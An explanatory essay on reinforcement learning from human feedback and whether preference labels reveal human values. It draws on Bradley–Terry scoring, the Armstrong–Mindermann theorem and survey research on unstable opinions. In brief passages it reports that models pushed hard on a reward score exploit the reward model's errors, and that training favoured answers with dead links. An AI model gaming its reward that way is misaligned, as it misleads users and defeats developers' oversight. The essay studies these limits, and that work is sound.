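# Do preference labels tell an AI what people value?

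## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. A person sees two outputs, usually answers to the same request, and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which output people would pick, then train the AI to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF is one of several methods that turn a program for continuing documents into an assistant that answers questions.

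Researchers often describe the aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback as aligning AI with human preferences or human values. The data are narrower than either. They are preference labels, which record that an annotator (the person comparing outputs, usually for pay) chose one output over another. A label contains almost nothing about how the annotator made the choice, and people disagree about whether an AI can learn values from it.

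### From two outputs to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human preferences to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They wanted to train for goals, such as a backflip, that people recognise on sight but cannot write as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, or demonstrate, because the robot's body is so unlike theirs. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

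The standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over a set of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs: four outputs give six pairs, nine give 36. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
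3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its state after the first step, because a model that chases the score too hard learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the contractors, so no person judges the answers. The reward model begins as a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing, so it doesn't need comparisons to learn what an apology or a recipe is. The comparisons teach it which answers to score higher or lower.

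This modest amount of data was enough to make labelers prefer the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Developers now usually repeat the steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example at the AI company Anthropic. For about five weeks, researchers there retrained their models roughly weekly on fresh comparisons and gave each new version to the annotators.

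### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all RLHF work uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every output has a score r. The chance that an annotator picks output A over output B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

If the scores are equal, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, d is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. A two-point lead gives 88% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Elo chess ratings use the same formula, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 rating points.

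Training starts with known choices and unknown scores, so it adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If A's score is one point higher than B's, a label for A adds an error of 0.31 and a label for B adds 1.31, so surprising labels move the scores more than expected ones.

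Only differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every output's score changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula also treats consistency as strength. If every annotator finds A very slightly better than B and picks it, the fitted gap will be large. If 73% of annotators find A far better and 27% find it far worse, the gap will be one point, the same as for a single undecided annotator who would pick A about three times in four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a weakness of pairwise data, which may hide how intense a preference is.

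The formula describes well how often people choose each option. Bai and colleagues compared the gaps between their reward models' scores with annotators' actual choices, and the results for a model trained on judgments of helpfulness lay close to the predicted curve. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, because the formula lets the error rate fall towards zero, while people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. Treating the score as a measure of what people want also requires assuming that annotators have preferences about the outputs to begin with and that the task captures them, a premise that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question in *Position*.

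### Where human labels stand in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the main alternatives. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Constitutional AI is a form of this in which written principles guide the model that judges. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with a program that checks whether the answer is right or the code runs.

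No program can check the remaining tasks. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), both preference judgments and rubrics, written lists of criteria for marking an answer, are used for such tasks. So automatic checking has taken over much of the work where human values were hardly in question, while labels are still used where those values matter most.

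AI companies confirm that they still collect preference labels, but they give few details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that training after the initial phase aimed at the values in a written constitution, and that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training materials. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. Outsiders cannot work out how much human labels, AI judges and written principles each contribute to a leading model's behaviour. Lambert adds that they also cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

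### What the dataset keeps and what it leaves out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a preference dataset usually contains the prompt, the candidate outputs and the label. It often includes timestamps and sometimes a code for the annotator, but usually lacks information about the annotator's state and working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the label "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. The table lists other factors that can affect a choice but have no place in the standard format.

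| What might be known about a choice | Usual status in the data |
|---|---|
| Prompt, outputs, which output won | Kept |
| When the annotator answered | Often kept |
| How long the annotator deliberated | Rarely kept as such; a timestamp does not separate reading from deciding or from a coffee break |
| How strong or confident the preference was | Sometimes collected, usually dropped before training |
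| Reasons for the choice | Seldom collected |
| What the annotator believed about the facts | No entry |
| Mood, fatigue, earlier tasks that day | Usually unavailable |
| Whether the annotator would later regret the choice | No entry |

Some of these gaps exist because researchers didn't ask, and others because they discarded the answers. Bai and colleagues let annotators mark how strongly they preferred one response, but used the marks to discard the weakest preferences and then counted every remaining choice equally. Christiano and colleagues let contractors declare two clips impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the database. That is reasonable if the goal is to fit a score, but an annotator who cannot compare two things has revealed something about their values that a score cannot represent. Because of cost, Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labeled only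 once, by one contractor, so those labels do not record whether the contractor later regretted the choice.

A preference label may not even record the standard the annotator used. Bai and colleagues largely let their annotators decide what "helpful" meant. They told annotators that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and found that annotators often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The label would be the same whether an annotator believed the link worked, never thought about it, or noticed it was dead and liked the answer anyway, although these reflect quite different attitudes to honesty.

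### Behaviour, preference, decision process and values

The word "preference" tends to cover several things, which an everyday case helps to separate. A shopper in a hurry takes the cheaper of two cartons of eggs. The lid shows hens in a meadow, but the hens that laid these eggs live in cages.

The behaviour is taking the carton. The preference is the ranking behind it. The shopper would rather have this carton than the other, as they understand the two, and would probably take it again tomorrow. The decision process is the series of steps that led to the choice. The shopper glanced at the lid, concluded that the hens roam outdoors, compared two prices and stopped looking. The shopper's values are what they care about and would, on reflection, defend as a reason for choosing, here saving money and not paying for cruelty to animals.

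The till receipt records only the behaviour. A second shopper, who gives no thought to hens, gets an identical receipt. So does a third, who grabbed the nearest carton while on the phone and may have had no preference at all. The first shopper's purchase conflicts with one of the values that guided it, because it also rested on a false belief. Someone who knew how that shopper decided could see this and correct for it. Economists have long distinguished choosing from preferring; Lambert traces the distinction to a 1973 article by Amartya Sen.

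A preference label records which answer an annotator chose, but not how the annotator reached that choice. Researchers also study whether the long chains of reasoning that many AI systems write before answering reflect how those systems reached their answers, but that is a separate problem with its own evidence. Even if developers could trace every calculation an AI made, they would still not know why an annotator had preferred one answer to another.

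### Three senses of "sufficient"

Whether labels are sufficient depends on the job, and discussions of RLHF easily run three jobs together.

The least demanding use of preference labels is to predict further labels. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models picked the same output as the unseen labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. Any two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models did almost as well as another labeler would have. But all the labelers had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. When Bai and colleagues compared their own judgments with those of their annotators, they agreed only about 63% of the time. A model's accuracy is always relative to the people whose labels it predicts, and Ouyang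 and colleagues accordingly describe their model as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people" and not to human values more broadly.

Identifying the evaluation behind a label is harder than predicting the label. An evaluation is identifiable if, given unlimited data and the stated assumptions, only one account of what the person cares about would fit. The egg receipts do not meet this standard because they fit both a buyer who cares about hens and was misled and a buyer who does not care about hens. Another thousand receipts for the same carton would not show which account is true. Prediction is unaffected, since the buyer makes the same purchase next week under both accounts. More generally, there is a proof that people's choices are not enough to determine their goals without assumptions about how they choose.

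Developers need to train a model whose conduct people would endorse in new situations, meaning that they would stand by their judgment of it after time, information and reflection. A shopping assistant trained on the first shopper's receipts would learn only that this customer buys the cheap eggs. It would do well until the shop started printing "caged" on the lid. The shopper would then switch cartons, but the assistant would keep ordering the cheap ones. If the shop had changed nothing, the assistant would have given no cause for complaint. A failure to identify values therefore does not always lead to bad conduct, but it does when circumstances change so that competing accounts of what someone values imply different choices.

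Optimisation alone can lead a model to produce kinds of output that no annotator has compared, because training moves it towards whatever scores highest. Bai and colleagues concluded that their scores reliably predicted people's choices within the range they had checked, but they found significant failures when training pushed the model towards much higher scores.

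## Can values be inferred from choices alone?

A complete list of what the egg shopper would buy in every shop, at every price and under every label would contain far more information than the shopper's receipts. We could use it to predict any future purchase. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this list would not determine what the shopper wants.

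Armstrong and Mindermann's paper belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to work out goals from actions. Researchers in that field already knew that several goals can lead to the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether the same number has been added to every reward. Some of it disappears if the observer watches someone who always acts optimally in enough different environments. But the observer also doesn't know how irrational the person is, and Armstrong and Mindermann described how this creates ambiguity that no amount of watching removes.

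### Policy, reward function and planner

A policy, π, gives the action a person takes in each situation, or state. A reward function, R, describes what the person cares about by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if p(R) = π.

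The basic theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner returns π for every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For example, a nurse who spends forty years relieving pain might want patients to suffer and be extremely bad at making that happen. To reject this implausible explanation, we need a reason that doesn't come from the nurse's behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that descriptions of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without an extra premise.

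### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

The theorem is more troubling because the wrong explanations can be very short. Armstrong and Mindermann showed how to build three such explanations for any policy. A simplified version of the egg shopper's world, with two states and two actions, illustrates how they work. The lid of the cheap carton either shows a meadow or reads "caged", and the shopper buys either the cheap carton or the expensive one. The cheap eggs come from caged hens in both states. The shopper buys the cheap carton when the lid shows a meadow and the expensive one when the lid reads "caged".

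A greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so it fits the shopper's choices if the reward is 1 for whatever the shopper does in each state and 0 for the alternative. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, so it fits if the sign of every reward is reversed. An indifferent planner follows the shopper's policy regardless of the rewards, so the rewards can all be zero. The table lists these alongside the explanation most people would give, that the shopper would rather pay more than support cages but believes the picture on the lid.

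| Explanation | Rewards under meadow lid (cheap, dear) | Rewards under "caged" lid (cheap, dear) | What an assistant maximising the reward would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Whatever the shopper buys |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The opposite carton each time |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Either carton |
| Misled by the lid | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | The dear carton each time |

All four explanations predict the same purchases in both states, so seeing the shopper react to the "caged" lid doesn't show which one is right. It would, however, rule out the simpler idea that the shopper always buys cheap eggs.

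The cost of acting on the wrong explanation can be large. Regret measures it, as the gap between the most reward any policy could collect and the reward that the chosen policy is expected to collect:

Regret(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). For any policy π that an assistant might follow,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

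Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible. The bound is half because every reward function has an opposite. Suppose an assistant buys the cheap carton with probability q. If the cheap carton is worth 1 and the expensive one −1, its regret is 2(1 − q). If the values are reversed, its regret is 2q. The greatest possible regret is 2, and the assistant minimises its worst-case regret by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of 1 either way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar case, in which an agent might be rewarded for being in either of two states. It can do no better than alternate between them, so it loses half the attainable reward.

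The bound applies to the worst case, in which every reward function is still possible. An assistant that could rule out the mirror-image values would do much better, but it would need a reason to rule them out.

### Does it help to prefer simpler explanations?

Scientists always have more theories than their data can distinguish, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. To test whether that works for inferring values from choices, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

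Any program that generates a planner and a reward function can also generate the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent explanations are close to that minimum length, because each adds only a line or two to the program for the policy. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour them, or at least not exclude them.

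A sensible explanation of someone's choices also has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour from the opposite values. The counterpart reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner reverses the signs back before acting. This adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a parent who loves their children and makes ordinary mistakes from one who hates them and fails at every attempt to harm them.

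Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include a great deal of detail about human error. They cite an experiment on anchoring in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

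This part of the argument is weaker. A very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate very complicated behaviour. If people's actions come from something like goals and biases, describing those might be the shortest way to account for the actions. However, the sensible explanation has to produce the policy and also identify which parts of it are mistakes, and nobody has found a short rule for identifying the mistakes from the policy. That is a reason to expect the sensible explanation to be longer, but it doesn't prove that it is. The argument from the reversed double does not depend on this difference in length.

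Which explanation is shortest also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, but for some pairs of languages that amount is enormous. If a language used the single symbol 0 for the sensible explanation, that explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

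This dependence limits the result, but it offers little help to anyone trying to infer values. To design a language that favours the sensible explanation, one would already have to know that explanation. The choice between an explanation and its double is especially sensitive to the language, and could go wrong if "take the lowest" is shorter to write than "take the highest". Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy it copies.

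### The same ambiguity in preference labels

In RLHF, the state is a prompt with two outputs and the action is the annotator's pick. The policy gives probabilities, because annotators are inconsistent, but the proof works in the same way. The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about the planner. Its usual form hides a sensitivity, β, which multiplies the score difference d:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

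Sensitivity (β) is how closely the annotator's choices follow the scores. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at very high values almost always picks the output with the higher score. The standard formula sets β to 1. If annotators pick output A 73% of the time, at least three explanations fit that result.

| Score difference, d | Sensitivity, β | Product, βd | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
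| 1 | 1 | 1 | A is somewhat better, and annotators are fairly reliable |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | A is much better, and annotators are careless |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | B is better, and annotators tend to pick the worse output |

Collecting more labels makes the 73% estimate more precise, but it determines only the product of the two numbers. An annotator who had confused the two buttons would produce exactly these data, so the negative sensitivity is possible even though it looks odd.

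If sensitivity (β) is positive and the same everywhere, the ambiguity matters little. Halving β doubles every fitted difference in score but doesn't change the ranking of outputs. In training, doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers tune anyway.

If sensitivity varies with the subject, the scores are distorted. For example, suppose a model writes recipes for people with kidney disease. Making a bland, unsafe recipe tastier is worth 1 point, and making it safe is worth 2. Annotators judge taste well, with a sensitivity of 2, but judge safety poorly, with a sensitivity of 0.5. They pick the tasty recipe over the original 88% of the time, because βd is 2, and the safe recipe over the original 73% of the time, because βd is 1. A reward model that assumes a constant sensitivity of 1 then scores the tasty recipe at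 2 and the safe one at 1. Training therefore favours the tasty, unsafe recipe, although the annotators value the safe one more. Collecting a direct comparison of the two recipes might expose the error.

Statisticians have proposed letting sensitivity vary. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the RLHF textbook, describes models with a separate sensitivity for each annotator or type of context. Suppose two annotators label the same pairs, and one picks A 88% of the time while the other picks it 73% of the time. The first might want the same thing as the second but be twice as sensitive, or might be equally sensitive but prefer A twice as strongly. The labels would be the same in both cases.

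*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that a single fixed sensitivity is inadequate for real feedback. Adjusting it in response to suspected bias improved reward learning even when bias was detected imperfectly, so an imperfect planner can still be an improvement. But a person or language model must decide which choices to trust less, and the paper warns of paternalism when a language model overrules what people explicitly chose.

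An annotator's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing what people believed about an AI agent's abilities changed their preferences between its actions. Two people who place the same weight on speed and safety may therefore choose differently. One who expects the trained agent to act flawlessly may prefer the quickest route, while one who expects it to make mistakes may prefer a longer route with more room for error.

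Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that every RLHF algorithm has to assume some account of how people form preferences. They tested whether researchers could influence people to express preferences in the way the algorithm assumes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from the work on identification that RLHF can produce useful behaviour, but that its scores don't measure people's welfare unless there is a separate reason to read them that way.

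### When the planner is only roughly right

Nobody expects a perfect model of human decision-making, so it matters whether a roughly right model gives roughly right values. Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, discussed this problem in the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem assumes unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on it in general.

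Christiano argues that accuracy is the wrong target, because a perfectly accurate model of a person lets an AI imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the AI needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," Christiano writes. Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model, because fitting behaviour more closely doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Christiano allows that a simple error model is about right for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally. Such a model probably fails for designing a city or running a company.

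In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains how a model can predict well and still be wrong about what produced the data. This can happen when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches reality. Steinhardt's example is a model that infers shoppers' tastes from the drinks they buy but has no information about the weather. People buy cold drinks on hot days, and the model may attribute this to something that happens to accompany hot weather, or underestimate how much shoppers care about the difference between drinks. More data doesn't fix the problem. When a straight line is fitted to part of a curve, its slope depends on which part, however many points there are.

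Steinhardt suggests judging such models by their predictions across many situations that differ from the training data. This would reveal the missing weather and the shopping assistant's failure to check how its customer reacts to the word "caged". It would not rule out the greedy, anti-greedy or indifferent explanations, because all three are constructed to predict every purchase in every situation. Wider testing can get the policy right, but dividing the policy into wants and mistakes takes a further step.

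Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out mathematically how much error the standard assumptions tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the Boltzmann model, in which people take better actions with exponentially higher probability. With just two options, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Their results depend on how much one wants to recover:

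- To recover only the best course of action, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of errors. It is enough that the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.
- To recover the full ranking of courses of action, it tolerates a wrong value for a positive sensitivity and no other error.
- A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error at all, even if one wants only the best course of action.

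This is fairly encouraging for tasks where annotators usually pick the better answer and only the top answer matters. RLHF also needs accurate differences in score, because training weighs the size of each gain against a penalty for drifting from the original model. If most annotators prefer the worse answer, their labels can't be relied on even to identify the best one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked whether small errors in the assumptions at least lead to small errors in the inferred rewards. They found no such guarantee for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward. For example, a person who is almost indifferent between two options acts in nearly the same way whichever one they slightly prefer, so a tiny mistake about their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference.

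The same holds for the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward when they have to wait for it. A reward function can include large early bonuses that later deductions cancel exactly, so they don't affect behaviour. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, they no longer cancel, and the remainder can outweigh the real reward. Discounting is relevant when people judge an AI agent's long sequences of actions, but not when an annotator compares two finished answers.

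These worst-case results show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might restore the guarantees, provided the true one isn't ruled out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about rewards, but better models reduced them. Improving the model of behaviour is therefore worthwhile, even though Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever remove all error from it outside very narrow domains.

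### How people manage to read each other

People routinely infer each other's goals and often reach the same conclusions. A friend who saw the egg shopper's purchases would conclude that the shopper dislikes cages and was misled by the picture. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and say their result is "no reason for despair". Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

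Weak assumptions might be enough to infer people's values from their choices, but nobody knows how few are needed. Assuming that people want something rules out the indifferent explanation. Assuming that they get what they want more often than they would by trying to avoid it rules out the anti-greedy explanation, and assuming that they are sometimes wrong about the facts rules out the greedy one. That still leaves patchwork explanations, in which a person is greedy in some situations and indifferent in the rest. Excluding those takes more assumptions, and someone who excluded them all would have written much of a theory of human error by hand.

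People also do not fully agree about goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's everyday success at reading minds also has limited bearing on the problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we treat things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes this from working out what people want in order to satisfy it. A desire attributed to someone can predict their behaviour well without being the one an AI should act on.

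RLHF already assumes that annotators are more likely to choose the output they value more. This normative assumption is usually reasonable, and it rules out the possibility that annotators value the opposite of what they choose. But the Bradley–Terry model also treats every error as random. If most annotators make the same mistake, the model can't represent it as a mistake. When annotators preferred answers with dead web links, the model could only score those answers as better.

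### Do process signals escape the theorem?

The obvious response is to record process signals as well as the choice, such as how long the decision took, the reasons the person gives or their brain activity. These signals are evidence of how the person chose, so it seems they should reveal the planner.

The theorem also covers decision times and spoken reasons, because both are behavior. If we redefine an action to include the choice, the time it took and the words that went with it, the same proof holds, because for any reward function some planner produces all three. Suppose the egg shopper explains, "I thought the hens lived outdoors." The shopper may mean it, or may not care about hens and want to seem kind. Even a complete record of everything the shopper would ever say fits both explanations, given a suitable planner for each.

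The extra signals can still be valuable because they let researchers rely on weaker assumptions. If people tend to decide faster when one option is much better, response times could help distinguish a strong preference in a careless annotator from a mild preference in a reliable one. If people are usually sincere, a remark such as "I pressed the wrong button" reveals a negative sensitivity that can't be seen in the labels. Similarly, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains its model on the reasons people give for choosing one clip of a robot's movements over another, because the choice alone does not determine the reward for each step. Assuming that people are mostly sincere is much less demanding than assuming that their choices contain only random errors, and researchers can look for cases where people are not sincere.

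The theorem treats a planner as a function from rewards to behaviour and ignores what happens in between, so evidence about the inner workings, such as brain recordings, can rule out explanations that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who holds a full house against Bob. Only one unlikely hand beats it, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls, and two opposite goals could explain her choice. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand.

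If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half. This would work only if the variable named "chance of winning" really stood for the chance of winning. A brain has no variable names, so a researcher who finds activity that rises when the shopper looks at the meadow on the lid still has to decide whether it reflects wanting the eggs, believing the picture or merely noticing the colour green.

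## Do annotators hold the preferences their labels report?

Any method that infers people's values from their choices assumes that they have values. One explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann could not rule out was that a person wants nothing and their choices reflect no goal. This is absurd as an account of a person's whole life, but it can be close to the truth about a single answer to a question they have never considered. Social scientists have studied such answers since the 1960s.

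### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which interviewers had asked the same American voters the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% of voters took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. Their first and second answers predicted their third about equally well. If voters had been changing their minds over time, the second answers should have predicted the third better than the first did.

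Converse proposed that some voters held firm opinions and the rest answered at random. If 6 voters in 20 held firm opinions and the other 14 answered at random, half of those 14 would take the same side again by chance, giving the observed 13 in 20. Critics replied that vague questions can produce the same instability in people who do hold opinions.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers changes a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option. The subject matters too. The voters Converse studied were much steadier about which party they supported than about the role of government and private business in housing.

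Comparing two answers on a screen is more concrete than taking a position on foreign aid, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotators have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of political neutrality, emotional support or harm, which annotators may never have made before.

### Preferences made while answering

People can also have plenty of relevant likes and dislikes but no settled ranking until someone asks for one. A constructed preference is a ranking that a person puts together while answering, so it depends on how the question was asked. The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered students pairs of bets such as these:

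- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students asked more for the riskier one. If both answers came from the same underlying values, the students would have asked more for the bets they had chosen.

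If the students had been careless, they would have made reversals in both directions, but 83% never made the opposite reversal. They also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward. Choosing has no such starting point, so that amount is the main influence on prices but not on choices.

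Higher stakes did not remove the effect. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers. They still priced the riskier bet higher in more than half of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In their transcript of one interview, a student had chosen the safer bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, while pricing the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, the student said these bids and choices were satisfactory.

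People like both good odds and big prizes, and the task affects how much weight each gets, so this student was not answering at random. Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking to consult and build one from whatever seems relevant. In RLHF, annotators may therefore rank answers differently when they score them one at a time than when they compare them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports such a mismatch in feedback from AI, where scores given to single answers and scores given to pairs disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons.

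*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to people who use AI systems. If people form preferences while interacting with a system, the system helps create the signal that developers train it on. Their satisfaction is then weak evidence that the system serves them well, because it may have shaped what they want.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Annotators with firm preferences can still interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Psychologists have repeatedly found survey questions that work differently across demographic and cultural groups.

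In a case Converse came across, interviewers asked members of a political elite whether federal aid for schools should go to segregated ones. Some said no because they opposed all federal aid for education, whatever they thought of segregation. Asking them to explain their answers would have exposed the misunderstanding. Repeating the question would not have, because each of them could have given the same answer every year.

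How developers should respond to disagreement among annotators depends on its cause. They might train models that adapt to different users if the annotators value different things, but they need to write a clearer question if the annotators disagree about what "helpful" means.

### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds, each with its own test and treatment.

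| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | What points to it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Very different scores for the same item on different occasions, with nothing in the content to explain them | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever considerations stood out at the time | Different scores when the wording changes and the meaning does not | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
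| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a badly designed task | Scores that make no sense, or choices that change when the answers swap places on the screen | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes | Stable scores that fit the annotator's related attitudes and behaviour | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add only about $250 to its cost. But repetition alone can't distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference, because both produce unstable answers. The researcher also has to judge whether the content gave the annotator anything to have a preference about.

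### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets. In the first, PRISM, people scored replies from AI models. The researchers searched it for pairs of near-identical material that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found 136 among 683 pairs. However, fewer than half of the 136 pairs contained identical replies, and different replies may deserve different scores. Only 44 pairs matched exactly in prompt, reply and model.

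They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

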